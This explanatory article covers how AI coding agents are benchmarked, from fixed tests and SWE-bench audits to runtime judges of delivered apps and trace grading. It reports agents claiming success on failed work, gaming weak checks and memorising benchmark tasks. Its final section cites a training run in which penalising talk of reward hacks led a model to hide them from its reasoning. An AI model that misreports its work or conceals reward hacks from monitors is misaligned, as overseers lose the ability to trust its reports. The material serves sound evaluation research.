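# Requirement-to-application evaluation: judging AI coding agents by how their delivered software runs

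## What it means to judge an application instead of its code

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to edit files, run commands and check results over many steps without a person's help. Researchers use benchmarks to compare coding agents. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether the agent succeeded. Usually, a program runs the agent's code and returns pass or fail. In requirement-to-application evaluation, the coding agent instead receives a written requirement for a whole application and delivers that application running. A person or an AI agent then uses the application and decides whether it meets the requirement. *WebGameBench* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave this approach its name and tested agents on 111 small browser games.

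### One request and four things to score

Suppose the request is for Breakout, the arcade game in which a player slides a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Before any agent sees the request, the benchmark's makers turn it into a frozen requirement, a fixed written specification that every agent builds from and is later judged against. For Breakout it would state the controls, what happens when the ball meets a brick or the bottom edge, how score and lives change, when the game ends and how the player restarts. Ideally it breaks down into statements that someone can check by playing, such as "Pressing the left arrow moves the player left," an example from You et al.

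Once the agent stops, a benchmark can score the agent's code, the record of its work, the build, or the game.

When an agent starts from an existing repository (a project's source files and their history), its contribution is a patch, the set of lines it adds and removes. When it starts from an almost empty folder, as it would here, its contribution is every file it wrote. Benchmarks usually run fixed tests on this code and seldom have people read it. Fixed tests are programs, written in advance, that return pass or fail in the same way for every submission. A fixed test for Breakout might call the function that handles bounces, pass it a ball moving down onto the paddle, and check that the ball now moves up. The test runs in milliseconds and will give the same answer next year, but its author has to know in advance which function to call. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar,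 Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) describes a benchmark, FEA-Bench, that gives agents the signatures of the functions they must write so that the tests can call them.

The agent also leaves a trace, which is the record of its reasoning, commands, tool calls and messages during the task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also counts intermediate results as part of the trace. For Breakout, the trace would show whether the agent ever opened its own game and pressed a key before declaring the job finished. OpenAI's *Trace grading*, a guide for developers, recommends scoring traces because they help explain why an agent succeeds or fails. Traces are weaker evidence about the result, because an agent can plan sensibly, test a good deal and still deliver a game whose ball sticks to the wall.

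A successful build is easy to check. A script installs the libraries the game depends on, runs the build command, starts a local server and confirms that the page opens.

Another way to judge the Breakout game is to play it. The delivered application is the software the coding agent hands over, once it is built, started and reachable by a user. The runtime judge is the person or AI agent that operates the application and decides whether it meets the requirement. For Breakout, the judge would press start, move the paddle, break a few bricks, lose every life on purpose and try to restart.

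An AI judge does this through browser automation. Tools such as Playwright and Selenium let a program open a real browser, click and type as a user would, and read the page's contents. They find those contents through the page's internal tree of elements. Many games draw straight onto a canvas, a rectangle of pixels with no elements inside it. Peng, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *PlayCoder* that the tester then has no tree to search and has to go by what is visible on the screen.

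### Why a game that loads can still fail the player

Breakout was one of the games on which You and colleagues compared two models. Kimi K2.5's version loaded but failed after the game started, because an error in the physics code of Phaser, a library for browser games, broke the control loop. In Claude Opus 4.6's version, the ball, paddle, bricks, score and lives all kept updating. A check that only tests whether a game loads would give both versions the same mark.

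A build translates and bundles source files but runs none of the game's rules, and loading runs the code for the first screen. The code for a collision, a lost life or a restart runs only when a player causes one, sometimes after minutes of play. In languages that check little in advance, such as JavaScript, the language of browser games, a faulty line produces no error until it runs. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw this effect in *From Code to Playable Systems*, where they had agents build the same games with different game engines. Scores were usually lower on engines whose scripts fail only at run time than on engines that compile and validate more before play.

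Some faults never produce an error. Peng and colleagues show a version of Flappy Bird, written by GPT-4o-mini, in which the bird flies straight through the pipes and the game never ends. A unit test (a fixed test of a small piece of code) can catch this by fixing the random seed or passing chosen coordinates to the collision function, though Peng and colleagues argue that it can't because the pipes appear at random positions. But somebody has to think of such a test beforehand and know which function to test, whereas anyone who plays for ten seconds sees the bird go through the pipe.

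These failures are common. In *Spec2Game* (2026), a benchmark in which models write games from detailed specifications, 99.2 percent of 630 projects had valid syntax, but only 61.6 percent ran stably for even a short time. Running stably is also much easier than playing correctly. Dong and colleagues had agents build complete games on five engines. The average score on each engine was between 8.9 and 9.7 out of 10 for importing, compiling and loading, but the evaluator could play through to the ending in only 16 percent of runs. One cause may be that agents rarely checked their own games, since the traces show that no configuration spent more than 13.3 percent of its steps playing or viewing its game. This can't be the only cause, because two models that both reached that share scored 29.9 points apart. *I-WebGenBench* (2026) found a similar problem in interactive scientific web applications,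 where models reliably produce pages that compile and look complete but struggle to make them respond coherently to the user.

### What makes a score valid

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it, here that the agent can deliver working software. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined 17 widely used benchmarks for AI agents and split validity into two conditions. Task validity requires that a task be "solvable if and only if the agent possesses the target capability". Outcome validity requires that the result of the evaluation "truly indicates task success". They treat each condition as an equivalence, so the whole chain looks like this:

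$$\text{ability} \overset{\text{task validity}}{\Longleftrightarrow} \text{task done} \overset{\text{outcome validity}}{\Longleftrightarrow} \text{pass}$$

Each link can fail in both directions. Task validity failed in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work, because some airline tasks were intentionally impossible and the benchmark counted an unchanged database as success. An agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks. Task validity failed the opposite way in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, because limits on how often agents could query the sites stopped them from completing tasks.

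Outcome validity failed in KernelBench, which checks code for graphics processors on random inputs. Zhu and colleagues estimate that it overstated the share of correct code by 31 percentage points because the inputs varied in value but never in shape or memory layout. Checks can also reject correct work. In the computer-use benchmark OSWorld, some checks broke when live websites changed their layouts, which lowered one leading agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed in detail, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

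The Breakout task would lack task validity if the starter folder already contained a playable copy of the game, or if the requirement included a sound file that no agent could obtain. It would lack outcome validity if the judge passed a game after seeing only its title screen, or failed a good one because one of the judge's clicks missed the canvas.

A benchmark's makers can check for such faults before testing any agent. Dong and colleagues first had engineers build every game with the help of coding agents. Their evaluator accepted all these reference games as solved, so the tasks are possible. It gave the untouched starter projects an average of 4.1 points out of 100, so an agent that changes nothing gets almost no credit. It also caught all 200 deliberately broken versions.

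Playing an application does not fully establish outcome validity when the request includes requirements about how the software is put together. A request for a playable Breakout has no such requirements, but Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, asked agents for a reusable software library and tested it through a demonstration page. One agent passed 221 of 222 behaviour tests without delivering a library.

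### Measuring agreement between a judge and people

When the judge is a language model, its verdicts need checking. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues ask for evidence of such a judge's accuracy, self-consistency and agreement with people. For a runtime judge, the simplest measure of human agreement is raw agreement, the share of cases in which its verdict matches that of people who examined the same software.

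Raw agreement can flatter a judge when one verdict is much more common than the other. Take two invented sets of 100 games each, where a person and an AI judge label every game usable or unusable:

| | Set A: most games work | Set B: half the games work |
|---|---|---|
| Both label it usable | 82 | 42 |
| Judge usable, person unusable | 8 | 8 |
| Judge unusable, person usable | 8 | 8 |
| Both label it unusable | 2 | 42 |
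| Raw agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |

Raw agreement is the same, but in set A the person found ten broken games and the judge caught two of them. A judge that labelled every game in set A usable without opening any would have higher raw agreement, at 90 percent.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. Write $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement to expect if the two sets of verdicts had nothing to do with each other. Then

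$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In set A, the judge and the person each label 90 percent of the games usable. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would agree on "usable" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of cases and on "unusable" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent, so $p_e$ is 0.82 and kappa is 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11. In set B, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score of the judge that never opens a game.

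Kappa and raw agreement are easy to confuse. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.853 between people and an automatic matcher, while You and colleagues report raw agreement of 85.0 percent on whether a game is usable. The numbers look similar, but if two verdicts are equally common, a kappa of 0.853 corresponds to raw agreement of about 93 percent, and raw agreement of 85 percent to a kappa of 0.70. Neither measure shows whether the people were right. If they played each game for only thirty seconds, a judge could match all their verdicts and still miss faults that take longer to find.

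### From function tests to playable games

Researchers once scored generated code mainly by how closely its text resembled a reference solution. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) objected that many differently written programs do the same job, and showed that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones. Their benchmark, HumanEval, instead runs the code on 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Their model Codex solved 28.8 percent with one attempt per problem, and the best scores have since passed 99 percent.

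HumanEval's problems fit in a single function. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses whole repositories. It contains 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects, and judges the agent's patch with tests from the project itself. The best model at the time, Claude 2, resolved 1.96 percent. OpenAI published a human-screened subset, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024. The leading score on that subset had reached 80.9 percent by February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described it as increasingly contaminated, meaning that tasks and their solutions had entered the models' training data.

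*WebGen-Bench* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, May 2025) has agents build websites from written instructions instead of working in an existing repository. Each of its 647 test cases names an operation to perform on the site and the expected result, and a browsing agent carries out these tests on the finished site. The checks are still fixed in advance, but the browsing agent can look for the right button wherever a particular site has put it. The best combination, the agent framework Bolt.diy running the model DeepSeek-R1, passed 27.8 percent of the cases.

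A year later, in May 2026, You et al. named requirement-to-application evaluation and defined it as scoring whether the delivered application satisfies the requirement at runtime, rather than scoring a code fragment, a patch or a trace. Their judge receives no list of test cases and works out what to check from the frozen requirement. They present their results only as evidence about delivering interactive software in a browser, not about general software engineering skill.

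## The case for scoring code and patches with fixed tests

People who prefer fixed tests to a judge want every submission tested and scored the same way. Earlier benchmarks of whole-program generation relied on human ratings or rough heuristics, which Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *E2EDev*, blame for inconsistent comparisons between systems. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the tasks in *FeatureBench* so that a program can determine the result without a person or a language model inspecting each submission.

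Fixed tests give repeatable results. In *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran their whole pipeline five times for three models on 38 projects. Every project's functional score was identical across runs, while measured running times typically varied by about 2 percent. Repeatability depends on freezing the surrounding software as well as the test. The research group Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it uses only 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones it has validated on its own machines.

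Fixed tests also take few resources to run once written, so researchers can score thousands of runs. Shayanfar and colleagues scored 14,922 runs across five benchmarks. Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, scored 3,495, with five attempts by each of seven models at each of 100 tasks. Repeated attempts matter because an agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. They allowed Pigott to report that Claude Opus 5.5's 3.6-point lead over GPT-6 Astra was not statistically significant.

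Finally, people can read a fixed test and dispute it. If it is wrong, a critic can point to the faulty line, and the benchmark's makers can correct it and rescore old submissions. No judge's opinion affects the scoring, though the test's author had to decide what counts as correct.

### How SWE-bench scores a patch

Each SWE-bench task comes from a problem that developers have already fixed. One task concerns Django, a Python framework for websites. Its issue text complains that the login function `authenticate()` "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". Scoring goes as follows:

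1. The benchmark restores the base commit, the version of Django's code from just before the fix.
2. The agent receives this code and the issue text. It does not see the tests.
3. The agent edits the code, and the benchmark records its changes as a patch. The developers' own fix, known as the reference patch or gold patch, adds two lines that make the function return early if the username or password is missing. The agent is free to solve the problem another way.
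4. The benchmark applies the patch and runs the fail-to-pass tests. These fail on the base commit and pass once someone has fixed the issue.
5. It also runs the pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after the fix and so reveal whether the patch has broken anything else.

If $c$ is the base commit, $p$ the patch, $F$ the fail-to-pass tests and $P$ the pass-to-pass tests, then

$$\text{resolved}(p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c + p \text{ passes every test in } F \cup P \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

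The benchmark score is the share of tasks resolved.

The two sets of tests catch different bad patches. Suppose an agent made `authenticate()` always return nothing. The function would no longer query the database when the username was missing, so a fail-to-pass test that counted queries would pass. But nobody could log in, so the pass-to-pass tests for ordinary logins would fail. An agent that changed nothing would fail the fail-to-pass tests.

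The all-or-nothing rule is strict. On FeatureBench, which applies it to larger pieces of work, Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code passed an average of 43.3 percent of each task's fail-to-pass tests but resolved only 11.0 percent of the tasks. The rule also covers only test results, so a project's maintainers might still reject a resolved patch.

### Fixed tests for whole applications

None of this requires an existing repository. A fixed test can also operate a finished application from the outside, as a user would.

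For E2EDev, Liu and colleagues collected 46 web applications from GitHub, including calculators, task managers and small games. Language models drafted requirements from the source code, and people checked them against the running applications. This produced 244 requirements. For each one, the models and five testing experts prepared one to seven scenarios in Gherkin, a structured form of plain English. "Given" sets the starting state, "When" describes the user's action, and "Then" states the expected outcome. A calculator scenario might be "Given that the display shows 8, when the user presses divide, 0 and equals, then the display shows an error."

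Python code carries out each step by finding the right button in a browser, clicking it and reading the display. A testing tool called Behave runs all 703 scenarios automatically. Every scenario passes on the original applications. A generated application meets a requirement only if it passes all of that requirement's scenarios.

The best combination was Claude Haiku 4.5 running in GPT-Engineer, a framework in which one model writes the whole project. It met 53.8 percent of the requirements and passed 69.4 percent of the scenarios. Liu and colleagues think the gap suggests that models build the main function but miss edge cases. Dividing the work among several model "roles" didn't help. ChatDev, which does this, met 44.7 percent of the requirements with the same model, at about eleven times the cost.

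Another multi-role framework, MetaGPT, met 5.4 percent of the requirements with Claude Haiku 4.5 and none with GPT-4o. These low scores seem to come largely from real defects in the applications rather than from tests failing to find the right buttons. Four experts examined a sample of the generated projects by hand and attributed 44 percent of MetaGPT's failures to faults such as missing files and syntax errors, and the rest to requirements that it had skipped or only partly implemented. All of these models are well behind the best of late 2026, so E2EDev's results are better evidence about the tests than about what agents can do now.

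Pan and colleagues apply the idea to Python libraries and tools in RAL-Bench. They give a model a short requirement based on one of 38 GitHub projects and have it write the entire repository in one pass. Functional tests, an average of 11 per project, then check the repository from outside. Pan and colleagues kept only tests that the original project passes, then checked the tests by planting two defects in each project. The functional tests detected all 76 defects. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest functional score of the 16 models, at 43.9 percent. Only 17.2 percent of failures came from repositories that would not build or import. In the rest, the software ran and then gave wrong results, crashed or hung.

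RAL-Bench also measures qualities that someone using an application might never notice. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, supplies a maintainability score ($M$) and a security score ($S$) based on the number of high-risk findings. Further tests measure robustness to bad input ($Rb$), speed ($E$) and use of memory and processor time ($Ru$). The combined score is

$$NF = 0.36M + 0.24S + 0.16Rb + 0.12E + 0.12Ru$$

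Maintainability is $M = r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the ratio of the generated code's maintainability index to the original's. Code as maintainable as the original therefore gets 0.5, and the original project, measured against itself, would get a combined score of 0.82 instead of 1. The security score is even easier to misread, because a program that does very little contains few risky lines. GPT-3.5-Turbo tied for the best security score, at 97.4 percent, although its functional score was below 30 percent. Still, a person clicking through an application would not measure maintainability or security at all.

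*OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), from Huawei, Beihang University and Fudan University, applies fixed tests to mobile apps. Each of its 153 tasks is to add a feature to a working app or make a repair. Scripts install the result on an emulated phone and operate its interface. Across eight models, 94.8 to 100 percent of the final apps built successfully, but the models completed 48.4 to 58.4 percent of the tasks. Fixed tests can therefore detect apps that build but don't work.

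### What the tests need to know in advance

As with the Breakout bounce test, whoever writes a function test has to know which function to call and where to import it from. A web page test needs a way to find the right button. Two applications can behave identically without sharing any of these details.

Pan and colleagues measured the effect on one project, Stegano, a library for hiding messages inside other files. GPT-5.2's functional score was 0.17 when the model had to choose its own module names and 0.67 when the prompt supplied them, a difference of half the available marks. Most of the improvement came from tests that could now locate the code. The result covers only one model on one task.

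Benchmark makers deal with this by putting the names in the requirement, as FEA-Bench does. RAL-Bench lists the expected modules and packages. FeatureBench gives the import path and full signature of each function, which Zhou and colleagues say guarantees that "a correct implementation will pass all associated tests". In E2EDev, GPT-4o gave each important button and field in the original application a test ID, a fixed label in the page's code. Both the requirements and the tests use these IDs.

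Agreed names make the tests dependable, but they restrict how an agent can build. For example, the requirement for a tic-tac-toe game might assign an ID to each of the nine squares, solely so that the tests can find them. An agent could ignore the IDs, draw the board on a canvas, and deliver a game that no player could tell from the original. It would still fail every scenario, because a canvas contains no separate squares for the tests to find.

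Supplying the names also does some of the design work for the agent. Shayanfar and colleagues warn that a team relying only on such tasks learns little about how an agent handles requests that don't supply names. The wording of the rest of the requirement also affects scores. When Pan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a clarified version of each requirement, its mean functional score rose from 41.8 to 49.7 percent, and a paraphrase raised it almost as much. The increase from clarification is larger than GPT-5.2's lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 in the main results, where no model scored above 45 percent, although Pan and colleagues call the differences small.

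Defenders of fixed tests can accept this trade. Every agent gets the same names, so the comparison stays fair, and developers often have to fit their work to an existing interface. The restriction is also milder when a customer might specify the same names. One task in *OpenHarmony Bench* asks for a green "Send" button that appears when the user types a message. A script can look for that word without constraining the code behind it. Browsing agents such as WebGen-Bench's relax the restriction further but bring a model's judgment back into the scoring.

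### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The most damaging criticism of fixed tests came from OpenAI, which had promoted them. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keeping 500. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4 percent of the 138.

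In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details missing from the issue. One issue was about making Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, read type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name causes an import error before the tests check anything. In another 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide and covered unrequested work. For example, SymPy's developers had fixed three bugs in one function of the mathematics library at once, and the benchmark tests for all three but describes only one. The remaining 5.1 percent had other faults.

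The 59.4 percent covers only the problems that o3 found hard, and amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or about 16 percent. That is still enough to make comparisons between the top agents unreliable. If no agent could pass those 82 fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84 percent. Yet DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports a score of 95.0 percent for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. To get that score on all 500 problems, the model would have to pass at least 57 of the 82. OpenAI described the faulty problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", so the model may have passed some by guessing well and others from memory.

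OpenAI found plenty of evidence that models had memorized the tasks. It used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, looking for details that could only have come from training. Given a fragment of the Django login issue, GPT-5.2 produced the class, the function and the exact condition that the developers had added. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and its fix from the task's ID alone.

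Such memories help more when tests are narrow. One Django task requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. An agent without that memory could write a sensible fix and still fail. OpenAI concluded that models that had seen the problems were more likely to succeed, but it did not estimate how much this raised any model's score, so there is no simple way to correct for it.

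### How newer test sets respond

Defenders of fixed tests reply that these are faults in particular tests and share a cause. Developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to a project) to check their own solution, not to judge someone else's. OpenAI gives much the same diagnosis and asks for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for evaluation, which is an argument for better fixed tests.

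The first replacement did not support this. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are longer but also come from the history of existing projects. A day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported a Claude-assisted audit of 100 of the benchmark's tasks. Many of the tests were too lenient. One task asks for a way to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. Another task's tests were copied from a buggy version of the project, so a correct solution fails.

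In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation to use the benchmark. The top pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Since only about 70 percent of the tasks are sound, the leading model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least about a tenth of the benchmark.

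Pigott's ExpertCrowd-SWE comes closer to what OpenAI asked for. Practising engineers write each request and its grader, which consists mostly of executable checks and gives partial credit. Before release, the reference solution has to score 1, and both the untouched repository and a change with no effect have to score 0. Just under half of the tasks also have trial patches for the grader to classify, which are the most direct answer to the audits. These patches are correct solutions with a different design, lazy solutions, or attempts to fool the grader. The alternative designs would expose tests as narrow as Pylint's, and the lazy patches would expose tests as lenient as those in the registration task.

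FeatureBench deals with prior exposure by making new tasks with little manual work. Its software runs a project's tests, traces which functions each one uses, and removes the code for one feature while leaving the others working. The agent has to put the feature back. Zhou and colleagues set up 24 projects with less than an hour of human labour and obtained 3,825 test environments, from which they selected 200 tasks. The removed code was public, so a model may have seen it in training unless the project is newer than the model. Specific Labs, a company that tests models on business software, avoids this by licensing private code, but its *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) has only ten tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest score on them, 38.8 percent.

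Top scores on the newer sets are well below 95 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 leads ExpertCrowd-SWE with 67.3 percent, and on 80 of the 100 tasks no model earned full credit in all five attempts. Pigott chose the tasks to be hard for current models, so low scores are partly by design. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), a model announcement from the company behind the coding agent Devin, compares eight models as of 24 November 2026. Among them, Claude Opus 5.5 scores highest on Terminal-Bench 4.1 (65.8) and FrontierCode 2.0 (47.3).

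Protecting tests from exposure conflicts with letting people inspect them. Pigott publishes 24 tasks and withholds 76, so outsiders cannot check the withheld tasks for the kind of faults that OpenAI found. *OpenHarmony Bench* releases everything, including the reference solutions, and treats each score as valid only for a dated version of the tasks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail that includes audit results, any hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked answers and a second score on whatever cleaner subset exists. A benchmark with private tests could publish most of that without revealing the answers, but readers would have to trust the auditor.

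## The case for scoring the record of the agent's work

OpenAI learned from GPT-5.2's written reasoning that the model had recalled when Django added `edit_only`, which no test result could have shown. Reading traces can therefore reveal when an agent got the right result for the wrong reason. A simpler case is the agent that passed τ-bench's impossible airline tasks by doing nothing, because its trace would have contained almost no actions.

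Traces also help explain failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". The agent was being tested on WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in business software. A check of the final state gives this agent the same zero as one that failed only at the last step. A developer who reads the trace learns that the agent fails to detect when its clicks have no effect.

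Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argued in *Agent-as-a-Judge* that SWE-bench's resolve rate gives little information about what goes wrong inside an agent. They proposed that a second agent examine the first one's work, including its intermediate steps.

### Agent-as-a-Judge and the DevAI tasks

To try this out, Zhuge and colleagues wrote DevAI, a set of 55 small AI-development tasks with 365 requirements. One task asks for a script that hides text in images, images at 1080p resolution, and control images containing the word "FUTURE". Each of these requirements depends on the one before it. Under the stricter of two scoring rules, an agent gets credit for a requirement only if it has also met the ones it depends on.

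Three agent frameworks, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted the tasks using GPT-4o. Three experts spent 58 hours judging the results separately and another 28.5 hours debating until they agreed. By their consensus, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands each met about 29 percent of the requirements under the stricter rule, but each completed only one of the 55 tasks. Counting only completed tasks would have given both a score of about 2 percent and left out most of the requirements they met.

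That is a good argument for partial credit, but the credit comes from splitting up the task, which fixed tests can also do. A trace helps when a step leaves no evidence in the files. For instance, the image task also asks the agent to check by eye that the text is in the images. Only the trace could show whether the agent did so, but none of the task's three requirements covers this check.

The judge checks the requirements one at a time. It maps the project's files and how they depend on each other, finds the files relevant to the requirement, and reads them, whether they contain code, images or video. It then retrieves relevant passages from the trace and gives all this evidence to a language model, which decides whether the agent met the requirement. Zhuge and colleagues had built three more components but got better results without them. The planning component was unstable, and a memory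 of earlier verdicts let one mistake lead to others. No component starts the delivered program and uses it.

The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the experts' consensus. The first row is calculated from how many requirements the experts marked as met when they ignored dependencies, and does not represent a real judge.

| | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "not met" every time | 78% | 55% | 57% |
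| Plain language model, with traces | 69% | 72% | 71% |
| Judge agent, without traces | 89% | 84% | 90% |
| Judge agent, with traces | 92% | 87% | 90% |
| Average single expert | 89% | 85% | 86% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 95% | 94% | 94% |

When it had the traces, the judge agent matched the consensus more often than the average expert did, even though the experts had helped form that consensus. Its agreement, corrected for chance, is a kappa of about 0.73 to 0.80. The judge agent took two hours and used $31 of model calls.

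But the traces contributed little. They raised the judge's agreement with the experts by about three points for two of the frameworks and not at all for the third, so most of its accuracy came from inspecting the delivered files. Adding traces lowered the plain language model's agreement with the experts on MetaGPT's requirements from 84 percent to 69 percent, which is worse than answering "not met" every time. The model also credited MetaGPT with meeting more requirements than the experts did. One possible reason is that a trace is full of the agent's own statements about what it has achieved.

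The result is also old, and the projects had at most a few hundred lines of code. Zhuge and colleagues collected the traces by hand, with a care they say is rarely possible in practice. Later work has applied the method well beyond DevAI. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a review, describes judges that run alongside an agent and monitor each decision as the agent makes it. Among the 2026 benchmarks that Dong, Ma and colleagues discuss, WeaveBench's judge inspects the finished work together with screenshots, files and actions, and Odysseys grades progress against a rubric at each step. CUARewardBench tests the judges, scoring how well they judge outcomes and process separately. All three benchmarks concern computer-use agents, which operate existing software by clicking and typing.

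### Correct runs marked as failures

Traces can also reveal mistakes in a benchmark's scoring. In July 2026, Dong, Ma and colleagues examined 150 public runs that five computer-use benchmarks had scored as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each read the complete traces, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including every run on which the models disagreed.

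They concluded that the benchmark's checker had wrongly rejected 16 of the 150 runs, or 10.7 percent. In one of these, an agent correctly listed the five posts among a forum's top ten that recommended a single book, but WebArena marked the run as a failure. Another seven runs, 4.7 percent, failed because the task was broken. For example, one OSWorld task required the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. Five runs remained unclear, and the other 122 were real failures.

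Much of this evidence was visual. When Dong, Ma and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and detected 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, while Claude changed 13 verdicts and detected 6 instead of 10. This matters for coding agents, whose traces may contain few screenshots of the running application because, as in the game-engine study, they rarely look at what they have built.

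The audit covered only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how many passes were wrong. The two models agreed less about why runs had failed (a kappa of 0.41) than about whether they had (0.71). People and models often disagreed about the verdicts, with kappas between 0.19 and 0.32 on the 104 reviewed runs, although that set deliberately included the hardest cases.

These agents use software rather than build it, so their traces can include the result of the task. If the task is to change a setting, for example, the last screenshot can show the changed setting. A coding agent's trace ends when the agent hands over its application, so it shows how the application behaves only as far as the agent tried it out.

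### What an agent's own tests and claims are worth

Coding agents check their work, mostly by running tests. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how much a reader could learn from these checks. They gave ten models chains of 20 requests drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. Hidden tests graded the code after each request, and the agents never saw the results.

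Cuadron and Gupta sampled 300 failed and 300 accepted requests from earlier runs of five models. In at least 43 of the failures (14.3 percent), a test that later failed in grading had also failed the last time it appeared in the agent's own test output. Anyone reading those traces could have caught the problem without a grader. The true share may be higher, because agents often print only a summary of their test results.

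The agents' closing messages were much less useful. Agents claimed success in 79.3 percent of the failed requests and 69.7 percent of the accepted ones. A confident message is therefore very weak evidence of success, though it isn't a sign of failure, because Claude Fable 5 accounts for much of the difference between the two rates. In the library-building experiment by Ma and colleagues, some hand-off messages also described a library that was missing.

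Passing tests were nearly as uninformative. Of about 55,000 submissions by all ten models, 8.6 percent failed the hidden tests for their request, compared with 8.3 percent of those that followed a passing test run by the agent. Self-testing correlates with success on Vibe Code Bench, a benchmark of web applications, but the findings are compatible because BOBA's agents ran tests before 97 percent of their submissions, so whether an agent had tested did little to distinguish good work from bad. The agents lacked tests that covered the whole request and everything it might break.

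One of BOBA's examples involves cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. GPT-5.6 had added three decorators, which are labels that a programmer places above a function, and each could register a command on its own. The next request, in a new conversation, was to let programmers stack them. The agent looked through the project's history, decided that "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve", and rewrote the decorators. All 41 application tests it could see passed, and it reported that the work was complete. Two hidden tests from the previous request then failed, because two of the decorators no longer registered a command when used alone.

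The trace shows the exact sentence where the agent made the mistake that caused this failure, but that sentence is easy to find only because the hidden tests had already located the fault. Without those tests, a reader would see an agent that appeared to follow good practice by checking the history, considering compatibility and testing its change before submitting.

Even when given the failing tests, reviewers often disagree about causes. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 each labelled 275 failures and chose the same cause for 55 percent of them. Models do worse when they have no known failure to explain. Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models whether finished implementations were correct, and the models were right 53 percent of the time, although they were judging the code and not a trace of how the agent wrote it.

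BOBA's grades come from fixed tests rather than from anyone using the software, so they share the weaknesses of such tests. When a model re-examined the most doubtful cases, it attributed 795 of 4,787 failures to tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. Some of the agents' claims of success that were counted as false were therefore probably true.

### When training rewards a clean trace

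Zhuge and colleagues hoped their judge would both produce benchmark scores and help train better agents, with its feedback on intermediate steps serving as a reward. If developers train agents this way, the agents may learn to write traces that score well without doing better work.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives evidence that this can happen. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that penalised reward hacks when the model discussed them in its written reasoning. Reward hacks are ways to earn a good score without properly doing the task. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned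 rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

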